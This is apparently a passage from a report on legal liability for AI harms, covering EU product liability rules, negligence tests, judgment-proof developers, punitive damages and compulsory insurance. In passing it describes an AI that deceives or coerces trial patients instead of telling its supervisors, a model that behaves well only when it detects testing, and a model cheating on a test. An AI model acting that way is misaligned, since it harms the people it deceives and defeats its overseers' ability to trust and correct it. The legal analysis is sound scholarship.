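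A compensation fund can pay in such cases because it doesn't need a defendant. The US vaccine injury programme, which Congress created in 1986, gets its money from a tax on each dose, and claimants don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers vaccine and nuclear schemes as models for harm from AI, but doubts whether taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that doesn't clearly produce a public good. A levy on developers would avoid that objection. The European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), also allows member states to set up funds for victims who can't collect from anyone, preferably without public money.

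However, victims have to be identified before a fund can compensate them. The vaccine programme has a table listing injuries and how soon after a dose each one should appear. Nobody could write such a table for the job applicants in "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", most of whom would never learn that an algorithm had rejected them. A flat levy also costs a careful developer as much as a careless one, so a fund is better at compensating people for diffused harm than at preventing it.

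### What a careful developer would have foreseen

Type 2 and Type 3 harms surprise the AI's creators, but that is no defence to a negligence claim if a reasonable developer would have foreseen them.

A developer also needs to know how much care is enough. The usual starting point is *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge with nobody aboard broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo of flour. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. In his formula, a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*:

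*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose the developer of the medication chatbot could have spent $300,000 to test how it responds to users who want to stop their tablets and fix the problem. Without the test, there was a 2% chance of a wave of relapses among 400,000 users that would cost $40 million. *P* × *L* is $800,000, so skipping the test was careless. Even if the test would have prevented the relapses only half the time, it would have been worth $400,000, still more than it cost.

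Suppose the developer could reasonably expect only 4,000 users. The loss falls to $400,000 and *P* × *L* to $8,000, so nobody could blame the developer for not spending $300,000. Underestimating the number of users, the typical mistake behind Type 2, therefore makes *L* too small, while underestimating the danger, the mistake behind Type 3, mostly makes *P* too small. A court would use the figures a reasonable developer would have had, so if similar apps had attracted hundreds of thousands of people, the developer couldn't rely on its own forecast of 4,000.

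Real cases rarely come with such figures. Hand admitted two years later that only the burden of a precaution can be measured, and often not even that. Judges usually instruct juries on reasonable care without mentioning the formula. The formula is still a useful check on a company's claim that a test was too expensive.

A developer can't necessarily excuse itself by showing that its competitors were just as lax. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried reliable radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt available precautions. OpenAI's position on sycophancy in April 2025 was weaker than the tug owners', because a rival already had a test for it.

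A careless party also normally has to pay only for *kinds* of harm that were foreseeable. In the *Wagon Mound* case of 1961, a ship's crew carelessly let oil leak into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire and damaged a wharf. The judges in London accepted that nobody could reasonably have known the oil would burn on water, so the ship's operators didn't have to pay for the fire. The extent of an injury generally doesn't have to be foreseeable. The party pays for all of it even if it is far worse than anyone expected, as when a light blow kills someone with an unusually thin skull.

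Defendants are therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the harm was bigger than they expected, but they may succeed by arguing that it was a different kind of harm. The company behind the hate speech leak knew what its text could do, so the size of the audience would not excuse the company. The advice bot's creators could argue that they might have foreseen bad advice to individuals, but not groups of friends leaving their jobs together. Even if that argument failed, they would probably win, because negligence law seldom compensates for lost income unless it results from physical injury or property damage. The same rule would defeat many claims over a flash crash.

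Under strict liability for defective products, a company may have a separate defence that the defect was undiscoverable. The EU directive allows this defence if the manufacturer proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, so a company can't rely on the limits of its own staff. After Williams and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on user ratings can teach a model to manipulate vulnerable people, a developer would struggle to argue that this problem was undiscoverable.

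The directive also takes account of what became discoverable while the manufacturer still controlled the product, including any period when it could send updates. The developer of the medication chatbot might have the defence for hospital admissions in January and lose it by spring, once complaints had exposed the problem. Countries have some freedom to remove the defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

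### Recklessness is narrower than Type 4

Under the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. The tree's third question also uses "substantial", but nothing in the tree corresponds to "unjustifiable". The extra question about reasonable care suggested earlier would draw much the same distinction. The tree classifies a careful laboratory whose model still carries some known risk as Type 4, but the laboratory is reckless only if that risk is too great to justify.

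The line between recklessness and knowledge is harder to apply to products with huge numbers of users. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each week, a company with 500 million weekly users can be practically certain that the chatbot will harm about 500 of them each week. Tort law (the law of civil wrongs) normally treats practical certainty as intent. But carmakers can be just as certain that people will die in their cars, and it would be odd to say they intend those deaths. The American Law Institute's more recent restatement of tort law avoids this result by limiting the rule to harm to a particular person or to someone in a small, local group.

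A reckless company can have to pay punitive damages on top of compensation. In California, a plaintiff must show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a despicable and conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have been personally involved in the conduct or approved it. An engineer's warning that no manager saw would not be enough, as under the rule suggested earlier for the tree.

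Ford's conduct over the Pinto met this standard, though the famous memo is weak evidence of it. The jury had awarded $125 million in punitive damages. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld a reduced award of $3.5 million, relying partly on evidence that managers knew about the car's poor crash-test results and went ahead with production.

### When a criminal's act lets the developer off

People who build AI to commit crimes can go to prison, and victims who can find them can sue. If the creators work for a foreign state, immunity usually protects the state itself from lawsuits. Victims may then sue the company whose product the creators used, and the company will argue that someone else freely chose to commit the crime.

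Under the traditional American rule, a careless defendant is not liable for an injury caused by a third party's deliberate crime, unless the defendant should have realised that such a crime was likely. The clearest exception is where the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. In an English case, *Stansbie v. Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief took a diamond bracelet. The decorator was liable for the loss because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out.

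For an AI developer, the equivalent of the lock is a safeguard against misuse. Anthropic had publicly reported on hackers abusing Claude before the GTG-1002 campaign, so it could hardly call the attack unforeseeable. The maker of a recipe app could make that argument much more easily if a poisoner used the app to find a strongly flavoured sauce. Anthropic's better defence would be that its safeguards were reasonable even though the attackers got past them. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the warnings about the shooter's first account matter so much because a specific warning makes a specific crime easier to foresee. The plaintiffs would still have to show that OpenAI owed the victims a duty to act on the warnings.

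It is harder to hold a developer liable for aiding the criminals. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack in Istanbul merely by running services that the group could use like everyone else.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes stronger protection for developers. Governments would authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and a certified developer would have to meet a heightened standard of care. In return, people injured by its customers' misuse of its AI couldn't sue the developer in tort. Ball argues that private bodies could keep up with the technology better than a single government regulator.

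The bargain gives developers a reason to accept oversight before anything goes wrong, which a lawsuit can't do. But a certified developer would gain little in court by taking a precaution that its certifier didn't require, even a cheap one that Hand's test would clearly require. Certifiers would also compete for business from the companies they judge, so the bargain depends heavily on Ball's safeguards against a race to the bottom.

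The EU directive's rule is nearly the opposite. If both a defect and a third party's act caused the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced. Safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements also count in deciding whether the product was defective. If a company sells a household robot with a weak password and a hacker uses it to injure the owner, the company can't avoid liability to the owner by blaming the hacker.

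### Expectation matters less under strict liability

The tree's middle questions matter much less when a product is defective. Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the medication chatbot fails this test, the patients have the same claim whether the company never imagined 400,000 users, thought the product was harmless or suppressed a report. An internal memo that moves the case from Type 3 to Type 4 wouldn't change their compensation under the directive, although it might support a separate claim under national law.

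Expectation is still partly relevant, because a court has to consider how people could foreseeably use the product, what it might learn after release and the specific needs of its intended users. Those needs could matter a great deal for an app aimed at anxious people. The standard is objective, so the creators' sincere belief that the app was safe wouldn't help them.

People whom the tree leaves out can also be liable. A deployer that sells the chatbot under its own name counts as its manufacturer, and the developer is liable alongside it as the maker of a component. The developer can avoid liability if the defect came from the deployer's design or instructions, such as an order to make the chatbot as agreeable as possible. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then markets it counts as a manufacturer too. If the maker is outside the EU, the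 importer and the maker's authorised representative are liable as well. If there is no identifiable company in the EU to sue, a distributor can become liable if it can't name one, or its own supplier, within a month.

This helps with Tran's example, in which a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open American model, and the chatbot gives people false health information. The company is easier to sue than the American developer, whose liability is unsettled. In the EU, a victim would at least have a list of possible defendants.

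Users can also be liable, for instance a doctor who carelessly copies a chatbot's dosage into a prescription. In California, everyone owes others a general duty of ordinary care, including the developers and users of a tool. A patient's own carelessness can reduce the damages she recovers, and a defendant would certainly argue that someone was careless if they stopped taking prescribed tablets on an app's advice.

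### Could the AI system be the defendant?

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the agent then harms someone, there may be no person left to sue, so the paper suggests that the law could let people sue the agent itself.

Their precedent is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and hear a claim against it. If the owner doesn't appear, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the claim. The law allows this because a ship is easier to seize than an owner who lives abroad or hides behind shell companies, not because anyone thinks the ship is conscious. A ship can be liable when its owner isn't. In 1868 the US Supreme Court upheld a claim against the steamship *China* for a collision that was the fault of a pilot the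 law had required it to take on.

By analogy, Leibo and colleagues think a court could seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. The agent would need a stable identity, which might come from an official register or a cryptographic address. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an agent could be sued without gaining the right to vote.

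The comparison with ships is weakest on compensation. A ship is valuable and can be in only one harbour at a time, so its owner usually comes to get it back. An agent's software may be easy to copy and its account may be empty, which would make a judgment against it worthless. If the agent does have an owner, the owner could also abuse the agent's liability by keeping the profits and leaving victims to sue the agent.

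After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount after his flight, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill to rule out such defenses, found no case in which a defendant had used one successfully.

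The bill is now section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Business groups had worried that the bill would also keep out evidence about what the AI did, but the final text, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer can therefore still argue that it couldn't have foreseen what its agent did, which may turn out to differ little from arguing that the agent acted by itself. The statute stops a known defendant from shifting blame to the agent, but it doesn't prevent anyone from suing an ownerless agent.

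### Liability law in December 2026

In 1996, Judge Frank Easterbrook argued that the internet needed its own law no more than horses did, and that courts should apply existing rules. Atkinson and Morrison (2024) revisit his argument in *Unsettled Law*. They think generative AI may be different enough to need changes to the law, and advise lawmakers to err on the side of acting early. Europe has gone further in this direction than the United States.

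The EU directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May changed the date from 9 December. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products. For a chatbot that changes every few weeks, the parties may well argue about whether a major update made it a new product.

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, but according to its preamble, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not strictly liable under the previous directive for a health tip that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when it should have said minutes. A chatbot that gives the same advice is a product, but its maker might argue that the injury came from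 the information rather than the software.

Victims can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for cases like those against OpenAI. Discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses don't count by themselves, so much of the harm in Critch and Russell's stories falls outside the directive. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

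The rules on evidence would have made it harder for X-corp to avoid liability on the grounds that nobody understands its system. A claimant with a plausible case can get a court to order disclosure, and if the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if proving it is excessively difficult for technical reasons and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

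Member states had until 9 December to put the directive into national law. By late summer, Reed Smith counted only three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and 12 with drafts. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally can't rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's carelessness caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's law therefore still governs claims for carelessness.

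California came close to adopting something like Ball's bargain. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the bill's March 2025 version as giving "civil immunity" to AI that a private body had certified. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one early version presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

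The version that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 has no such protection. By January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for recognising independent AI auditors, but no company has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from AI, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, in the text that GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces. This seems the right weight to give an audit. X-corp passed its audit because the auditors couldn't understand its system, and a similar certificate might have protected it under the earlier version.

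Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would move developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law for defective designs and inadequate warnings. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their system to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents about how the model works and its known limits, and it would lose the protection if it was reckless. Either bill lapses if Congress has not passed it by the end of the term on 3 January 2027.

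## Harms too large for anyone to pay for

All of these rules depend on a company being able to pay if it loses in court. A company that can't pay is judgment-proof, and this affects its behaviour long before any trial. If it can lose only what it owns, it has no financial reason to guard against harm that would cost more than that, even if everybody agrees it would be to blame.

The economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, set out the standard analysis. He points out that a person with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that would cost him $30,000. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of care, *h* the harm the accident would do, and *y* the company's assets. Society does best if the company chooses the *x* that minimises

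*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

Under strict liability, the company will instead minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × (the smaller of *h* and *y*)

Suppose an AI developer has $50 billion, and its new system has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. A safeguard that cuts the chance to 0.5% is worth $5 billion to society (0.5% of $1 trillion) but only $0.25 billion to the company (0.5% of $50 billion), which can't lose more than it has. Even if its managers fully understand the danger, the company won't pay more than $0.25 billion for the safeguard, though society would benefit at any price below $5 billion.

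It may also release a system that nobody should release. If the expected harm to everyone is $10 billion but its own expected liability is only $0.5 billion, it will release the system to earn an expected $2 billion.

Shavell shows that the problem is milder under negligence, because a company that takes enough care owes nothing. Suppose the safeguard costs $0.4 billion. Under strict liability, the company expects to pay $0.65 billion if it buys the safeguard (the price plus the remaining risk) and $0.5 billion if it doesn't, so it doesn't buy it. Under negligence, buying the safeguard ends the company's liability, so it pays only the $0.4 billion and buys it. But if the safeguard cost more than $0.5 billion, the company would not buy it even under negligence.

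Real companies don't follow this formula exactly. Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, notes that the formula leaves out future profits and everything managers value besides money. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He thinks founders' overconfidence and the race for customers distort their decisions more.

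Trout also thinks that the largest technology companies could survive a $20 billion judgment, but that several startups probably couldn't. His figures are from 2025, and the leading startups have grown a lot since then. However, their market value is a poor guide to what victims could collect, because investors might flee after a catastrophe. Some harms would also cost far more than any of these companies could pay. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, by one estimate (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

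### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should charge AI companies for uninsurable risks while the companies can still pay. If a system causes a harm that reveals a much larger danger, the injured person would receive punitive damages that reflect the larger danger.

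His example, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces them instead of telling its supervisors. Some of them fall ill and sue. Nothing catastrophic has happened, but the developer has released a system that will deceive people to finish a task. The punitive damages for one plaintiff would be

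*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

*N* is the total expected harm from the developer's conduct for which nobody could practically collect compensation. *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensation and *CT* is the total compensable harm the conduct was expected to cause, so *CP* / *CT* is the plaintiff's share. *EP* measures how much precautions against her injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the chance of her injury also halve the catastrophic risk, *EP* is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average of this measure over all compensable harms.

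In the $1 trillion example, victims could collect $50 billion and would lose the other $950 billion. With a 1% chance of the loss, *N* is $9.5 billion. Suppose the system's expected compensable harm is $100 million, one deceived patient's injuries come to $2 million, *EP* is 1 and *EA* is 0.5. She would receive

$9.5 billion × 0.02 × 2 = $380 million

on top of her $2 million. A patient with equally serious injuries from a misprinted dosage table, with an *EP* of 0.1, would receive $38 million.

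If the estimates are right, the company expects to pay about *N* in punitive damages over all its cases. The safeguard halves *N*, which saves the company $4.75 billion. It also saves $0.25 billion in ordinary liability, for a total of $5 billion, exactly what the safeguard is worth to society. The best argument for Weil's proposal is that the court doesn't need to know which safeguard the company should have bought, because the company now has a reason to find out.

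The $380 million is also 190 times the patient's compensation. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of nine times her compensation would be $18 million, which would remove most of the incentive. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises the constitutional problem and adds that juries' estimates would vary widely. A company might therefore see spending on good lawyers as a safer investment than spending on good safety research.

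Weil suggests that organisations that test AI models could estimate *N* by examining particular routes to disaster. For each route, they would estimate how likely the system is to be capable of it, and how likely the system would be to take it if capable. The total would be a minimum, since nobody can list every route. The jury would have to use the risk that a reasonable developer would have estimated beforehand, ignoring that the system has since misbehaved and that its owner has presumably withdrawn it.

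Weil concedes that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that reveal a larger risk without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore allow the extra damages only where the cheapest further precaution against the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. This rule would not help with a system that behaves well until it can do enormous harm, because courts would have no earlier accident to examine.

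### Capped liability and the nuclear precedent

Trout (2024) proposes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the developers of the most advanced models be strictly liable for disasters and serious near-disasters. Only the developers would be liable, up to a fixed cap, and they would have to carry insurance.

His model is nuclear power. Private companies in the 1950s were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could ruin them. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which now works in layers:

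1. The operator of each large reactor site buys private insurance, about $500 million of it as of 2024.
2. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute to the rest, up to a fixed sum per reactor. This brings the total to roughly $16 billion.
3. Beyond that, the operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether to help the victims.

After a serious release of radiation, operators give up most of their usual defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. Victims can still sue a reactor's designer, but the operator's cover pays. Trout's version would go further by making the developer the only possible defendant.

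Trout argues that a legal cap on liability need not worsen the judgment-proof problem, because a company's assets already cap its liability. If the legal cap is well above those assets and the company must insure up to it, more money is at stake. The company then pays for the risk every year through its premiums, including the part that exceeds its assets.

Companies won't buy such insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's man with $30,000 insured himself for $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would cover losses he would not otherwise have paid. A legal requirement solves this, but Shavell warns that it can backfire if the insurer can't see how careful a company is, because a fully insured company then has no financial reason to take care. If the insurer can see this and price the policy accordingly, the company will take the right amount of care. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory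 liability insurance* (2005) compares compulsory insurance with requiring companies to hold enough assets, which avoids that problem but can exclude small firms whose activity is worthwhile.

There is some evidence that compulsory insurance reduces harm. Judson Boomhower's study of oil and gas producers in Texas, which Trout cites, found that they did less environmental damage after the state required insurance. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants. When one utility ignored warnings from the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the Institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs. But a strict government regulator also oversaw these plants, so it is hard to tell how much the insurers contributed.

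The main objection to the nuclear model is that the insurance market is too small. In his 2025 paper, Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. For the developer with $50 billion, that would raise the value of the safeguard from $0.25 billion to $0.35 billion, still far short of $5 billion. The richest developers therefore could not buy enough private insurance for Trout's earlier plan, which sets a cap well above the company's assets.

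By 2025 he had largely changed his argument. Insurance would help mainly by making somebody outside the race look hard at catastrophic risks, and only under certain conditions:

- The law has to make liability clear and strict. Otherwise an insurer may save more by helping a client to avoid lawsuits than by preventing accidents. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden.
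- Each policy has to be large. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention.
- The insurer has to keep the benefit of its own safety research. He therefore favours a single specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual that the developers own together, and he would stop a developer from simply insuring itself through a subsidiary.
- Claims have to arrive reasonably soon. Asbestos claims came decades after the exposure, when it was too late for higher premiums to change anyone's behaviour.

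Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, which did not fund the paper. His conditions are too demanding to read like a sales pitch. The mutual is the hardest one to accept, because competing developers would set one another's safety rules in private.

The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to strict liability itself, arguing that it can greatly raise the cost of insuring against injury and so hurt the people it is meant to protect. This objection is serious for customers, who pay for a company's insurance through its prices, but weaker for a stranger who never bought the product and would otherwise bear the loss alone.

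### What insurers have done about AI

In 2025 most business insurance policies didn't mention AI. Brokers generally expected them to cover the small losses AI had caused so far, such as those from a chatbot's invented facts, and courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour. Insurers then began to remove the ambiguity. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, for use from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to do so yet.

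Other insurers were moving in the opposite direction. Tran reported in January 2026 that major insurers were piloting policies for losses from chatbot errors. The two trends are compatible, since an insurer can exclude a risk from its general policies and sell separate cover priced for that risk. In the meantime, a small company like the deployer of the medication chatbot may have no cover for its main product. It would then be judgment-proof even against ordinary claims.

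Very little of this affects catastrophes. According to Trout, existing insurance policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on any one claim.

### Making rivals or the government share the risk

If insurers can't cover the losses from a catastrophe, other AI developers might. Benjamin Gil Friedman's proposal for "shared residual liability", described on Oxford Law Blogs, would make all the leading developers jointly liable for whatever the responsible developer can't pay. Each would then have a reason to monitor the others.

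Suppose there are five developers with $50 billion each. The safeguard is still worth only $0.25 billion to the company that needs it, but it is worth another $1 billion to its four rivals, who together have $200 billion at risk. The five should be willing to pay up to $1.25 billion for it, which is five times what the company would pay alone but only a quarter of what the safeguard is worth to society. Each rival would also prefer to leave the watching and paying to the other three.

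The nuclear industry is a discouraging precedent. American reactor operators have shared liability in this way since 1975, but Trout notes that they set up an effective system for policing one another only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

Trout proposes that the government insure otherwise uninsurable risks. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on how likely experts think a disaster is. The government calculated the nuclear version of this fee crudely, by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed number, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more carefully.

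To get better estimates, Trout would survey independent experts and the developers themselves using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. In theory, each person then does best by answering honestly, as long as most others do. Developers would still want to understate the danger to lower their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee, but the developer could then exaggerate the danger to raise its rivals' fees. He would rely on the independent experts to outnumber the developers.

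A fee's main advantage is that the company pays before any harm occurs. If the experts are right about the 1% and know about the safeguard, the fee gives the company the same incentive as Weil's punitive damages, without depending on a smaller accident happening first. But a developer gets no credit for a safeguard that the experts haven't heard of or don't trust. Weil makes a similar argument against an AI risk tax in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, saying it is hard to tell how much a particular decision by a laboratory adds to the danger.

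Weil agrees with Trout that developers should have to carry insurance. A Harvard College (2026) notice of one of his talks describes a combination of strict liability, punitive damages and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

### Victims in other countries

In 2023 an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had generated a false claim that he was guilty in a bribery scandal. He dropped the idea, but Tran uses the case to show how many questions come up before a court considers the harm. Somebody has to decide which country's courts can hear the claim, whose law applies and what the injury is worth, which varies greatly between countries. Even if the mayor had won at home, he might have had to persuade an American court to enforce the judgment.

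*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. Without them, developers could move to places with weaker rules and keep their assets there.

Even with a treaty, the developer's $50 billion would pay only five cents on the dollar of the $1 trillion loss. If the loss is spread over a hundred countries, victims in the developer's home country will probably reach the courts first, and there may be nothing left for the others. An international nuclear treaty in force since 2015 deals with this by reserving half of a shared fund for victims outside the country where the accident happened, and it gives that country's courts the sole right to hear claims. Both rules work for a reactor because it is in one place, but a developer may train a model in one country and run it on servers in twenty others.

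Countries also have to join a liability treaty before it can bind them. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated farmland across Europe. The Soviet Union belonged to no nuclear liability treaty and paid other countries nothing, so several of them compensated their own farmers. Tran doubts that governments competing to lead in AI will agree to anything better.

### When no one is left to sue

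If a catastrophe kills everyone, no plaintiff, court or insurer will be left. Trout observes that governments are also judgment-proof against this risk. Compensation is pointless, so any remedy has to work before the catastrophe happens.

Punitive damages for near misses would come early enough, but they can quickly grow too large for a developer to pay. Weil's clinical-trial system has a one in a million chance of causing human extinction. If a court values each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, roughly in line with the figures US agencies use, extinction costs $80,000 trillion. One millionth of that is $80 billion, which is more than our developer owns. The developer would be judgment-proof against the damages meant to solve the problem, even though this calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

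A fee in advance doesn't have this weakness. A company that can't pay $80 billion can't start the training run, so the fee works as a ban. It might then be simpler for a regulator to forbid the run or require safeguards, which Shavell lists among the other remedies. He also mentions prison, which can deter people even when their company has nothing left to lose. Regulation and prison both depend on the authorities knowing what to forbid, and a regulator that knew this wouldn't need most of the methods described above.

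### Which types these remedies reach

These measures all work by changing what a developer expects to pay, so they fit willful indifference (Type 4) best. In such cases, managers already know about the danger and are weighing it against profit, so expecting to pay more for it can change their decision.

Developers whose technology turns out worse than expected (Type 3) don't see the danger, so they won't act on what it could cost them. Compulsory insurance may still help, because the insurer has to estimate the risk itself and the developer has to pay the resulting premium. Such insurance helps much less when the harm is bigger than expected (Type 2). A small team that releases a free program for a few colleagues won't think of buying catastrophe insurance, and Trout's government scheme would cover only models that take a lot of computing power to train.

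Criminals (Type 5) can't insure against harm they intend, and most couldn't pay for a disaster. The developer whose model they used could still owe damages under Weil's proposal, which counts misuse as part of *N*. Ball's plan would protect certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse, so they wouldn't owe these damages.

With diffused responsibility (Type 1), there is often nobody to hold liable. Weil accepts that liability can't realistically deal with AI misinformation in elections, or with a laboratory that speeds up a race by publishing details that help its rivals catch up. His formula shows why. In the Production Web, the disaster happens even if any one company holds back, so the harm that each company's conduct adds, *N*, is close to zero. Shared residual liability doesn't solve this, because it applies only after a court has found one developer liable. Making the developer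 the sole defendant helps when responsibility is spread along a single supply chain, as with the medication chatbot, but not when the harm involves five chatbots from five developers.

Governments (Type 6) escape liability for different reasons. They are often immune from lawsuits, and when they do pay, the money comes from taxpayers, not from the officials who made the decision. Weil thinks officials respond to political pressure much more than to damages, and that liability would matter even less if a government took over the leading laboratories. He suggests looking into AI systems that refuse to break the law, whoever gives the order. But a government would have to agree to use such systems, and the governments most likely to abuse AI have the least reason to agree.

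## The same cases sorted by mechanism and by accountability

Fines, fees and insurance affect whoever has to pay, so choosing among them depends on knowing who is accountable. To stop a harm from happening again, engineers need to know how the system produced it. A mechanism-based taxonomy is designed for that purpose, and it often groups the same cases quite differently than an accountability-based one does.

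The table below sorts ten cases by mechanism and by accountability. The mechanisms are the three causes in Grey and Segerie's textbook chapter: misuse, misalignment and "systemic" risk, which is much the same as structural risk. One case, a model that behaves well only when it can tell its developers are testing it, is invented.

| Case | By mechanism | By accountability |
|---|---|---|
| The Production Web | Structural | Type 1, diffused responsibility |
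| The 2010 flash crash | Structural | Type 1, diffused responsibility |
| Hate Speech Leak | Misuse of leaked text | Type 2, bigger than expected |
| The Indulging Advice Bot | Structural: friends reinforced each other's decisions | Type 2, bigger than expected |
| The Cynical Email Helper | Misalignment: trained on drafts sent | Type 3, worse than expected |
| The Corrupt Mediator | Misalignment: trained on engagement | Type 3, worse than expected |
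| The model that recognises tests | Misalignment: deception | Type 3, worse than expected |
| Harmful A/B Testing | Misalignment: tuned to attract users | Type 4, willful indifference |
| The GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Misuse | Type 6 for the attackers, if they worked for China; Type 4 for Anthropic |
| The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 | Misalignment: cheating on a test | Type 3 or Type 4 |

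The two columns agree most at the extremes. If nobody is in charge, the mechanism is usually structural, and if the creators want to hurt people, it is usually misuse. The columns differ more in the middle because the tree's second and third questions are about what a developer believed, and the same training fault can occur regardless of that belief.

### One fault, two types

Critch and Russell point out the connection between the Corrupt Mediator and Harmful A/B Testing. In both stories, a system learns to create problems that only its owner's product can solve, because the company rewards it for engagement or for new users. An engineer could recommend nearly the same fix for both, which is to stop rewarding use and start measuring whether people are better off.

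The mediation company would learn something new from that report, because nobody in the story warns it and the damage is a slow decline in trade that no country can easily trace to software. X-corp's employees had already told their managers that the company lacked adequate checks, and the managers carried on. Another memo would probably not stop them either, so X-corp needs somebody outside the company who can force a change.

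The two stories belong to different types only if the analyst treats X-corp's managers, who avoided finding out, as if they had known. Otherwise both stories are Type 3. A clear warning to the mediation company would also move its story to Type 4, even if its software stayed the same.

### One type, two faults

The Cynical Email Helper and the model that recognises tests are both Type 3 if their developers expected no substantial risk. The two cases require very different technical work.

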